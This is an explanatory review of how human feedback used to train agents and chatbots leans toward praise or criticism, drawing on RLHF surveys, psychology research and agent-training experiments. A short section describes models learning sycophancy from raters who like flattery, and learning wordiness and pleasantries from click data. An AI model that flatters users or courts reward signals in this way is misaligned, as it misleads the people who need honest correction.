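# Praise and criticism in human feedback: how the balance is skewed and what the skew does to trained agents

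## What is evaluative feedback, and how can it be skewed?

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of how good or bad some behaviour was. A trainer gives it by pressing a "good" button when a robot picks up the right cup, and a chatbot user gives it by clicking the thumbs-down under an answer. It differs from a demonstration, where the person performs the task, and from an instruction, where the person says what to do. Developers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots, largely because judging a task is often easier than doing it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the human judge to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still improve it.

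Each judgement has a valence, either positive (praise, reward, a thumbs-up) or negative (criticism, punishment, a thumbs-down). Feedback has a praise skew when it is more positive, in frequency or strength, than the behaviour warrants, and a criticism skew when it is more negative. Lopsided feedback is not necessarily skewed, since an agent that does well should receive mostly praise. The effect of a skew depends on the training method. A uniformly generous rater does no harm if the method uses only the differences between scores, but with some other methods the same generosity changes what the agent learns.

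### From a judgement to a change in behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule it learns in training for choosing what to do or say. In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts, a person scores the action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning in which a person supplies the reward that would normally come from a game score or sensor reading. Zhang and colleagues describe a system from 2011 in which pressing one button counted as +0.5, pressing the other as −0.5, and pressing neither as 0. The system learned useful behaviour from consistent trainers and did worse with inconsistent ones.

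Scoring every act by hand is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements to predict how a person would score a response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop of two phases. In the first, the system collects human judgements and fits the reward model to them. In the second, it trains the policy on the predicted scores, without anyone having to watch. Any habit of the raters that the reward model has absorbed therefore affects the scores of behaviour that no rater saw.

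Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well under human judgements, usually through a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models. Developers first teach a model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Automatic checks can supply the reward in fields such as mathematics, while RLHF mainly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, where a rater's generosity or severity can affect the feedback most.

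One setting of the learning algorithm that affects what a skew does is the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent values later reward against immediate reward. The agent multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. With γ = 0.9, praise that will arrive in ten steps is worth about 0.35 of the same praise now. With γ = 0, only immediate reward counts, and researchers call the agent myopic. Knox and Stone (2014) noticed in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that designers had consistently discounted human reward more steeply than programmed reward. The discount factor usually doesn't matter for chatbots, because RLHF treats a whole reply as a single action.

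The baseline is the average or expected reward. The algorithm subtracts it from each reward so that the learner responds to how much better or worse the reward is than expected. Suppose a rater gives most answers an 8 out of 10. An answer with a 7 then counts as −1, and the learner becomes less likely to repeat it, even if the rater meant the 7 as praise.

### Four forms of feedback

In live reward and punishment, a trainer watches the agent and reacts to its actions as they happen, by key press, mouse or voice. Timing is the main difficulty. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, while their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The robot therefore made roughly 6 to 24 more decisions before the trainer pressed the button, and the software had to work out which decision the trainer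 was reacting to.

With **ratings on a scale**, a person gives a number to a finished piece of behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines such a rating as a mapping from the thing judged to a value in a fixed set, which in its experiments is the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The scale doesn't mark where criticism ends and praise begins, so one rater can mean a 6 as praise and another can mean it as criticism.

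**Thumbs and emoji** show whether users approve, but not how strongly, and they come only from users who choose to click. The choice of buttons can also skew the feedback, since an app that offers a heart but no frown collects no criticism. Other methods can skew feedback toward criticism. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that read feedback from brain activity, and one widely used signal is the brain's reaction to seeing an error.

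In a **pairwise comparison**, a person says which of two responses is better or calls them equal. This is neither praise nor criticism, because it doesn't show whether either response is good. As Lambert points out, the winner may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers. Kaufmann and colleagues consider consistency the main advantage of comparisons. A rater who judges items one at a time has to remember the same standard and apply it to each, whereas a rater comparing two items can judge them against each other. But each comparison conveys little information, so a reward model needs many of them.

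### Five things that can be skewed

Feedback can be skewed in how often people praise or criticise, how strongly they do it, where their neutral point lies, who stays silent, or how heavily the learner weighs praise and criticism. In an invented example of the first four, raters score ten answers whose true quality rises in equal steps from −9 to +9. An even-handed rater would score each answer at its true quality. The other columns show four raters, each skewed towards praise in a different one of these four ways.

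| True quality (= even-handed score) | Frequency: token praise for two bad answers | Strength: praise doubled | Neutral point: −4 instead of 0 | Silence: mild faults go unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | −9 | −9 | −5 | −9 |
| −7 | +1 | −7 | −3 | −7 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −1 | none |
| −3 | +1 | −3 | +1 | none |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +3 | none |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| +3 | +3 | +6 | +7 | +3 |
| +5 | +5 | +10 | +9 | +5 |
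| +7 | +7 | +14 | +11 | +7 |
| +9 | +9 | +18 | +13 | +9 |
| **Praise : criticism** | 7 : 3 | 5 : 5 | 7 : 3 | 5 : 2 |
| **Average score** | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

Skew in frequency is the easiest to count. Knox and Stone call it reward positivity, meaning whether a trainer gives more positive than negative rewards, and by what ratio. The polite rater in the table is reluctant to criticise, so she gives two bad answers +1. This also distorts the ranking, because the answer of quality −7 now scores higher than those of quality −5 and −1. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a commercial chatbot, found that the ratio of positive to negative clicks differed markedly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could then predict the clicks by recognising the kind of use, without assessing the answer.

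Counting praise and criticism doesn't reveal a skew in their strength. The effusive rater criticises as often as she should, five times in ten, but makes all her praise twice as strong as it should be. If the software recorded only a thumbs up or thumbs down, her feedback would look balanced.

A rater's neutral point is the quality of behaviour at which they switch from criticism to praise. The easily pleased rater switches at −4, which raises every score she gives by 4. She and the polite rater produce the same seven-to-three tally, so no one could tell them apart by thumbs alone, but she still ranks all ten answers correctly.

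The point that people treat as neutral can also shift with the agent's past performance. MacGlashan and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain tiles. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same middling route. Workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to +50, and their average for the first step of that route was +9.8 if they had watched a bad dog, −18.3 if they had watched an alright one and −10.8 if they had watched a good one. Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the others, and its average was positive because these workers were rewarding an improvement.

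Raters also differ from one another. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of reviewers who scored recordings of an AI agent, changes in the agent from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%. Severe reviewers were harsher than their colleagues on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but barely differed from them on matters of fact, such as whether the video froze. Subtracting a fixed amount for each reviewer would therefore correct the scores on some questions and distort them on others. AI judges have the same problem. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech and found systematic differences in severity and in how they used the scale.

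Silence is the absence of feedback on behaviour that the person saw. Every score in the last column of the table is accurate, and the skew comes entirely from the missing scores. How much harm they do depends on how the software interprets them, and the correct interpretation depends on the rater. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) uses dog training as an example. Silence from a trainer who gives treats and seldom scolds means "wrong", whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds means "right".

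In their model, a trainer might stay silent after 10% of the actions she thinks correct and 90% of those she thinks incorrect, and misjudge one action in ten. She would then be silent after 18% of correct actions (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and 82% of incorrect ones. A learner that knows her habits can treat silence as strong evidence of a mistake. If she were equally likely to stay silent after correct and incorrect actions, silence would carry no information. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it.

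Feedback from the users of a public chatbot is also skewed because many users stay silent, so the data covers only the people who react and the moments they react to. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted to the final, concrete answer instead. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions, although no user had criticised the questions.

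A learning algorithm can skew feedback even when the rater is even-handed. If it counts each criticism double, a −3 acts as a −6, and the agent learns exactly what it would have learned from a rater who criticized twice as harshly. Designers sometimes want the learner to treat praise and criticism differently. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had found that people use positive and negative feedback differently, and in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* they considered a learner that also interprets the two differently.

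Outside an invented example, we don't know the true quality of what is being rated. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed research on workplace ratings and found that psychologists were using "leniency" in conflicting senses. Some meant ratings higher than the behaviour warranted, while others meant an average above the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint test assumes that the typical employee is mediocre, but employers select and train people to be better than that. The test fails for chatbots for the same reason. If 80% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs-up, its users may be kind or the chatbot may be good.

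Saal and colleagues also separate leniency from restriction of range, where scores bunch together too closely to distinguish good work from better. Leniency can cause this bunching. If the scale in the table stopped at +9, the easily pleased rater would have to give her three best answers the same score, and her scores would no longer rank all the answers correctly.

### Giving praise and liking praise

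A rater who praises too readily is easy to confuse with one who likes being praised, but the two tendencies affect scores differently. Praising too readily can raise every answer's score equally, while a liking for praise raises only the scores of answers that flatter the rater. A rater can have one tendency without the other, so feedback that is skewed toward criticism overall can still reward flattery. For example, a stern rater might take 4 points off every answer but add 6 for a compliment. If an answer of quality −3 opens by admiring her question, it scores −1, while plain answers of quality −1 and +1 score −5 and −3.

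Pairwise comparisons would not help with a rater who likes flattery, because the flattering answer would win its pairs. Her taste pushes a model towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user who needs correction or resistance. Lambert mentions one possible precaution, having someone who did not write the prompt judge the answers, so that the judge is not the person being flattered. This is awkward in long conversations, where the judging has to happen in real time for the exchange to continue.

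Clicks from real users can mix a habit of giving praise with a taste for receiving it. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, people typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The user may only be saying a polite goodbye, but a model that learns from the click is still rewarded for the pleasantries, as if the user liked them.

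## What does psychology say about giving and receiving criticism?

Psychologists have evidence that bad events affect people more than good ones, and also that people tend to speak and rate positively. The first finding suggests that raters will criticize too much, because errors affect them more than successes, while the second suggests that they will praise too much. One proposed way to reconcile the findings is that criticism hurts the receiver more than praise pleases them, so the giver softens the criticism or withholds it.

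### The evidence that bad outweighs good

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning, health and feedback, and concluded that bad things generally have a greater impact than an equal amount of good. Many good events can still outweigh one bad one, so a person can have a mostly happy life, or a worker can get mostly good reviews, even if each bad item counts for more.

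Leary and colleagues ran two experiments on how acceptance and rejection affect self-esteem. In the first, they told participants that a group had chosen them, that it had rejected them, or that chance had decided. Only deliberate rejection changed participants' self-esteem. In the second, they told participants whether someone who had listened to them talk about themselves liked them. Rejection lowered their self-esteem below its earlier level, while acceptance had no significant effect. In another study, criticism from teachers changed students' views of their own performance more than praise did. The students rated the praise as more accurate but the criticism as a better sign of what the teacher really thought, possibly because they discounted praise as politeness.

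These experiments measured how people felt about themselves, not whether they did better next time. The evidence Baumeister and colleagues gathered may also be skewed. They could not search databases systematically for words as common as "good" and "bad", so they started from about 100 replies to an email sent to a society of psychologists. People answering such a request were probably more likely to mention striking asymmetries than studies that found no difference. It is also hard to match good and bad events for size. Baumeister and colleagues cite a comparison of lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents, but concede that nobody can show the two events to be equally large.

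People also defend themselves against criticism. Baumeister and Cairns found that people avoided reading it or mentally argued with it. Participants prone to these defences remembered praise better than criticism overall. But the best-remembered feedback in the experiment was a small amount of criticism in a mostly favourable report, and these participants remembered it best. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that people are less defensive when feedback is generally good, which would mean that criticism has the most effect when it is rare.

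Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divided the bias into four elements:

- Negative potency: a bad event has more effect than a good one of the same objective size, such as losing $100 compared with winning $100.
- Steeper negative gradients: as an event approaches, a bad one becomes worse faster than a good one becomes better. They call the evidence for this minimal.
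- Negativity dominance: a mixture of good and bad feels worse than the sum of its parts. If losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, the two should cancel out. Under negativity dominance, the combination still feels bad.
- Negative differentiation: people have more varied words for bad things, and more varied responses to them.

Negativity dominance matters most when a rater has to give one score to a long answer. Suppose she would give each of its four good paragraphs +1 and its one error −3. These scores add up to +1, but she might still score the whole answer below zero. Negative differentiation suggests that written complaints may be more detailed than written compliments, but a thumbs-down button doesn't record that detail.

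One of the 2001 reviewers said in an interview for the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* that they had searched hard for cases where good was stronger than bad, all else being equal, and found none. Money is a good test of that claim because gains and losses come in the same units.

### How strong is loss aversion?

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists measure it with a coefficient, λ (lambda). In the simplest version, a person accepts a coin toss if the possible win is more than λ times the possible loss. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally has a λ of 1, while someone with a λ of 2 will risk $10 only for a chance to win more than $20.

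Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who introduced loss aversion, estimated λ at 2.25 in 1992. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used stricter inclusion criteria and got 1.31, and only six of their 19 studies found significant loss aversion. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites a reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data that kept only lotteries whose gains and losses were equally large and came in no particular order, which lowered λ to 1.07.

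| Estimate | λ | Win needed to risk $10 on a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | $22.50 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | $19.55 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | $13.10 |
| Reanalysis with equal gains and losses | 1.07 | $10.70 |

Much of the disagreement over loss aversion is about method. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) examined a popular procedure where the possible win stays fixed while the possible loss grows from one question to the next. One such list paired a $100 win with losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Because none of the losses exceeded the win, people had little room to show that they cared more about gains. Random answers would give an average λ (the weight on losses relative to gains) of 3.47.

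The order of the questions also mattered. In a lottery task, the average was 1.59 when the losses rose steadily and 1.32 when they came in random order. Zeif and Yechiam suspect that some people treat a rising list like a multiple-choice exam and accept only the best bargain.

They then ran five studies with 2,001 participants, using losses both smaller and larger than the win, in random order. They found no loss aversion for small amounts, a λ of 1.16 for average losses of $40, and a λ of 1.54 for amounts such as $100. Yechiam also worked on the reanalysis that produced 1.07, but other researchers had similar doubts. In *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, Ert and Erev (2013) identified six features of experiments that make loss aversion more likely, including large numbers and presenting the safe option as the status quo.

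In most of this research, people are told the odds. Feedback is closer to learning from experience, where loss aversion may be stronger. Busch and Pachur, in *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?*, pooled the datasets that allow a direct comparison of the two, with more than 430 participants per condition, and found more loss aversion among people who had learned the outcomes by sampling them. One explanation they consider is that people learn from losses and gains at different rates.

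There is good evidence that people weigh large losses more heavily than large gains. For small stakes, the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Clicking a thumbs-down is a small act for most raters, so there is little support for a fixed rule that one criticism counts as much as two compliments. Some designers have nevertheless built loss aversion into a training algorithm.

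AI judges may pick up the bias from reading descriptions of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed two language models abstracts from the three meta-analyses above and then offered them coin-toss lotteries. The models' loss aversion followed the amount reported in the abstract, even though the papers describe loss aversion as a bias. The researchers instructed the models to use only the information provided, which encouraged copying, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it hasn't been shown a paper.

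### The evidence for a positive lean

In 1969, Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, which is that people everywhere use positive words more often and in more varied ways than negative ones. Their evidence came from small studies across several cultures.

Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive), with 5 as neutral. Each word received 50 ratings, about five million in all. The median word was above neutral in every collection, and rarer words were nearly as positive as common ones.

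This is strong evidence about vocabulary but weaker evidence about feedback. The raters saw words one at a time, so "good" counted as positive even if people often wrote "not good". A positive vocabulary also doesn't prove a skew toward praise. People may use positive words because most of what they talk about is pleasant.

Rozin and Royzman accept that positive biases are well documented, and they describe Guido Peeters and his colleagues' explanation of how these coexist with negativity bias. It makes sense to expect good events because they are more common, and to watch for bad ones because they are more urgent. On this account, a person can be optimistic by default and still react sharply to a fault.

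The psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues describe a similar pattern. They use the term "positivity offset" for the tendency to treat roughly neutral things as mildly positive, and they say that negative feeling grows faster than positive feeling as events become stronger. In an invented example, something has good and bad features of equal strength *x*. The good features produce a positive feeling of 2 + *x* and the bad ones a negative feeling of 1.5*x*, so the net feeling is 2 − 0.5*x*. This is +2 when the thing has no merits or faults (*x* = 0) and becomes negative when *x* is above 4.

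A rater with this offset has a neutral point that is too low, like the easily pleased rater in the earlier table. She would praise a bland answer but might still be harsh about a brilliant one with a serious mistake. Her ratings would be too positive or too negative overall depending on which kind of answer she sees more often. The offset varies between people and is smaller in those with depression.

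### Why people hold back bad news

In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, each participant learned that someone about to arrive had a phone message with good or bad news from home. Participants passed on the good news more readily. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design aimed to rule out other reasons for silence, such as the recipient's past behaviour or an expected punishment for the messenger.

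Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, measured how many seconds people wait before sharing bad news. In one experiment, 165 participants had to report a high or low score on a phony test to the close friend or stranger who had taken it. They waited longer before revealing a low score, whether to a friend or a stranger.

Researchers disagree about whom people are protecting when they withhold bad news. The friends-and-strangers experiment suggested that messengers worry about how they will look, a motive called self-presentation. That worry is reasonable. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which a research assistant drew a number to decide whether participants won $2, and a colleague read out the result. Participants who lost liked the colleague less, although the colleague had no part in the draw.

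*It's More Than Self-Presentation* suggests that people hesitate to share bad news more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient than from concern for appearances. In this experiment, 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good, and the channel made no difference.

People hold back bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders in every city except Madrid returned more of the cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important. This is a problem for anyone who relies on such reports, because the bad news that went missing was important.

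Givers may also misjudge what receivers want. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments with a bogus personality test that reported both good and bad traits. A slight majority of the people delivering the results preferred to start with the good traits, generally because they were uncomfortable opening with bad news. More than three-quarters of the recipients wanted the bad news first.

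### Leniency at work and online

Managers who appraise employees face a similar problem, and their ratings can also affect someone's pay. Saal and colleagues pointed out that a high average alone does not prove leniency, but comparing ratings made for different purposes partly addresses this. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997), a meta-analysis of 22 studies covering 57,775 ratings, found that ratings for administrative decisions, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development. Differences in how well the employees worked are unlikely to explain this gap.

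Ratings in online marketplaces also skew towards praise. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers reported in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* (2015) that nearly 95% of Airbnb properties averaged 4.5 or 5 stars out of 5, while hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. Part of the gap reflects differences between the properties. But Airbnb guests have often dealt with the host personally, and they may hesitate to leave a low rating that could reduce the host's future bookings.

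In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers rated freelancers. Public ratings rose over the years, but private ratings did not rise with them. When the platform began showing pooled private ratings to other employers, those started to rise too. The researchers' explanation is that employers avoid giving below-average scores because they don't want to harm freelancers. This raises the average, so a score that used to be harmless, such as four stars, can become a criticism of the same work, and employers start to avoid that score as well.

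Hu, Pavlou and Zhang found in *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006) that 53% of the Amazon products they examined had ratings with two peaks. The ratings typically form a J shape, with some one-star reviews, few in the middle and a great many with five stars. When the researchers had every member of a group rate the same product, most ratings fell in the middle. They therefore attribute the J shape to who leaves reviews, since people with strong opinions are more likely to write one and people tend to buy things they already expect to like.

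### Where the reconciliation fails

If people soften criticism to spare the receiver, they should soften it less when their rating can't hurt anyone. Consistent with this prediction, ratings are lower when they are collected for research than when they are used to decide pay, and clients rate freelancers lower in private than in public. This explanation works best when one person judges another and the judgement has consequences.

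Tact explains the skew in product reviews much less well. Five-star reviews dominate even though a product has no feelings to hurt. Withholding criticism should remove mostly bad reviews, but the most noticeable gap in a J-shaped ratings distribution is among lukewarm reviews, including mildly positive ones. Selection explains this pattern better.

The claim about receivers also has problems. It depends on criticism weighing more than praise, but the experiments on small sums found no general difference, and people sometimes forget criticism or argue it away. The link between the claims about givers and receivers is also uncertain, because a giver who fears looking bad might keep quiet even if criticism hurt the receiver no more than praise pleased them.

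People who give criticism do not always hold back. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls telling flight instructors in the Israeli Air Force that rewarding improvement works better than punishing mistakes. An experienced instructor disagreed. He said that cadets he praised for a well-executed manoeuvre usually did worse on the next attempt, while cadets he shouted at for a bad one usually did better.

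The instructor's observations were right, but they didn't show that shouting works. How well a manoeuvre goes depends on both skill and luck, and a very good or bad attempt usually involves unusual luck. The next attempt is therefore likely to be closer to average, whatever the instructor says. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Kahneman demonstrated it by having the instructors throw two coins at a target behind their backs. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved.

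An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the correlation between one attempt and the next is 0.4. An attempt 10 points above average will then be followed, on average, by one 4 points above, and an attempt 10 points below by one 4 points below. Now suppose that praise adds 2 points to the next attempt and shouting takes away 2. The praised cadet still drops, from +10 to +6, and the cadet who was shouted at still improves, from −10 to −6. To the instructor, shouting would seem to help and praise to hurt, although the reverse is true.

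*Specious Learning About Reward and Punishment* (Schaffner, 1985) tested whether people misjudge the effects of praise and reprimands. Participants used both to try to make an imaginary schoolboy arrive on time. A computer had set his arrival times in advance, so their feedback had no effect, but 70% concluded that reprimands worked better than praise. Anyone who adjusts feedback based on the next attempt can make the same mistake, including someone training an agent whose behaviour varies by chance, and could learn to be harsh even if they started out kind.

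The reconciliation is also incomplete because the person judging is often affected by what they judge. A chatbot user who gets a wrong answer has had a small bad experience before deciding whether to rate it. Negativity bias could therefore make the rating harsher, while reluctance to criticise could make it kinder. If people are reluctant mainly because they fear upsetting someone, they should be less reluctant to criticise software, unless they treat it as someone who can be upset.

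## Do people who train an agent praise more than they punish?

In most experiments where people train an agent by live reward, they praise more than they punish, sometimes even when the agent is doing badly. However, people punished more than they praised in one study whose agents kept failing, and the imbalance disappeared in another where people had to judge every possible move. Trainers also differ in what they mean by a reward and by silence, so it is hard to tell how much of the imbalance reflects a bias toward praise.

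### The counts

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Participants could communicate with the robot only by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They trained for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could then do alone.

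All but one of the participants succeeded, and on average 69.8% of their messages were positive. Knox and Stone report that 16 of 18 participants already gave mostly positive feedback in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against the researchers' first suspicion, that the robot earned more praise because it had improved.

Knox and Stone also examined the records of 46 other trainers, 27 who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill by rocking back and forth. Forty-five of them gave more praise than punishment in total, and one car trainer gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment, though many of those agents averaged less than one line.

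These eight are the strongest evidence that trainers praise more than the behaviour warrants, but they don't quite prove it, because the trainers reacted to play as it happened, and an agent can place many pieces sensibly and still ruin the game with a few bad moves.

The tendency to praise more than punish was weaker in a later experiment by Knox and Stone, in which online workers used a reward key and a punishment key to teach a simulated robot to find water in a grid. Different groups trained robots with different discount factors, and two-thirds of the 42 trainers gave more reward than punishment. This included all ten trainers of fully myopic robots (discount factor 0) and five of the eight whose robots had a discount factor of 0.7. At 0.99 and above, most trainers punished more than they praised.

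The far-sighted robots could collect more reward by staying away from the water, so they often failed to reach it and their trainers had more to criticise. When Knox and Stone changed the task so that robots with discount factors below 1 generally did well, the link between far-sightedness and punishment disappeared. Trainers therefore seem to have turned negative in response to failure, though the eight Tetris trainers show that people don't always do this.

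Some studies measured how much feedback people gave but did not show whether it was mostly praise or punishment. Cobot, a software agent in the online text community LambdaMOO, learned from users' reactions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months, or about 12 per user. Sophie's trainers, who had come to teach, gave about three messages for every four actions.

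In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Visitors gave slightly more feedback when they could see how their friends' and relatives' agents were doing. The published figures combine rewards and punishments.

A more recent pilot study, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm trying to move a soft toy. Each person watched four clips of the robot with a cute face, which had large, low-set eyes, and four with a plainer face. Half the clips were clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plainer one.

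Both ratios are above 1, but averaging ratios exaggerates a lean towards praise. Suppose one person gives three rewards for every punishment and another gives three punishments for every reward. They balance each other, but their ratios (3 and 0.33) average 1.67. The result for the plain face is therefore compatible with no overall lean.

### Criticism by silence

Counting rewards and punishments leaves out the moves that a trainer watched without reacting. Loftin and colleagues looked at these moves in a simple game. Rats approached from 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the trainer taught a virtual dog to run towards the correct edge. Some groups saw a different agent instead, such as a robot. After each move, trainers could reward, punish or do nothing.

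The researchers sorted the training sessions into four strategies. "Balanced" trainers responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones. "Reward-focused" trainers responded to most correct moves but not to most incorrect ones, while "punishment-focused" trainers did the reverse. "Inactive" trainers seldom responded to either.

| Training sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
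|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Paid workers, dog | 151 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Paid workers, robot | 188 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Paid workers, snake | 64 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Paid workers, arrow | 43 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

More than half of the volunteer sessions were reward-focused, compared with about one in nine of the paid sessions. This is partly because the researchers had recruited some volunteers from online dog-training groups. But in every row of the table, far more trainers gave no feedback on mistakes than gave no feedback on successes.

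The share of positive feedback can overstate how often a trainer thinks the agent is right. For example, if an agent gets 10 of 20 moves right, a reward-focused trainer might reward nine of the correct moves, punish one of the incorrect moves and ignore the rest. Nine-tenths of her feedback would be positive, although she thinks the agent is right only half the time.

Loftin and colleagues also estimated how often trainers rewarded a wrong move or punished a right one. The error rate was 8.5% among the volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid workers, so praise for mistakes was rare. Trainers in this game praised more than they criticized mainly because they withheld criticism. However, right and wrong moves were easy to tell apart in this game. Trainers may praise more mistakes in a game like Tetris, where a move can be partly good.

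### Four explanations for the lean

Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people treat the agent as a social being that needs encouragement, and that they may feel bad about punishing it. Some comments in the study by Eggers and colleagues support this. Participants encouraged both robots, and one said that the robot "is trying his best". The cute face also drew a higher ratio of praise, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061).

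Evidence from the dog game supports this explanation less well. Trainers who wanted to spare the agent's feelings should have punished an arrow more readily than a dog, but the share of paid sessions that were reward-focused was only slightly higher for the dog (14%) than for the arrow (12%). It was 10% for the robot and 9% for the snake. Loftin and colleagues also tested a dog that cried out when punished. The reward-focused share was 24% for that dog and 10% to 14% for a silent one, but the differences in strategy between the groups were not significant.

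A trainer can also favour praise for practical reasons. Several of Sophie's trainers told the researchers that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Dog trainers often favour praise too. In the first of the two volunteer studies by Loftin and colleagues, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. The second study could not test this well, because only four of its participants had no such experience. If trainers favour praise because of their beliefs about teaching, the preference should vary with their background.

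People may also stop punishing an agent because punishment seems to have no effect. Sophie's learning algorithm produced no immediate, visible reaction to praise or punishment. Thomaz and colleagues thought that a trainer who had just punished the robot might feel ignored and stop punishing it. They planned a new version in which the robot would undo its last action after a punishment, where possible.

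One of Knox and Stone's trainers reported the opposite, that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only punishment worked. So trainers do notice which key gets results. But this can hardly fully explain the skew in Sophie's Kitchen, where most trainers gave more positive than negative feedback from the first quarter, when they had had little time to become discouraged.

The fourth explanation is that some positive messages were instructions. Sophie's trainers could click on an object to attach a message to it. The researchers had told them that all messages were feedback, but 15 of the 18 sent messages about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. These messages could not have been rewards for a past action, so the trainers apparently wanted the robot to pick the object up. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object messages were about the last object the robot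 had used.

Guidance could help explain why the skew towards positive feedback appeared so early, because many trainers tried object messages at first and stopped when they seemed to have no effect. But some of this guidance was negative, meant to warn the robot off an object. The study did not separate guidance from judgement in its total, so we can't tell how much of the 69.8% was ordinary praise.

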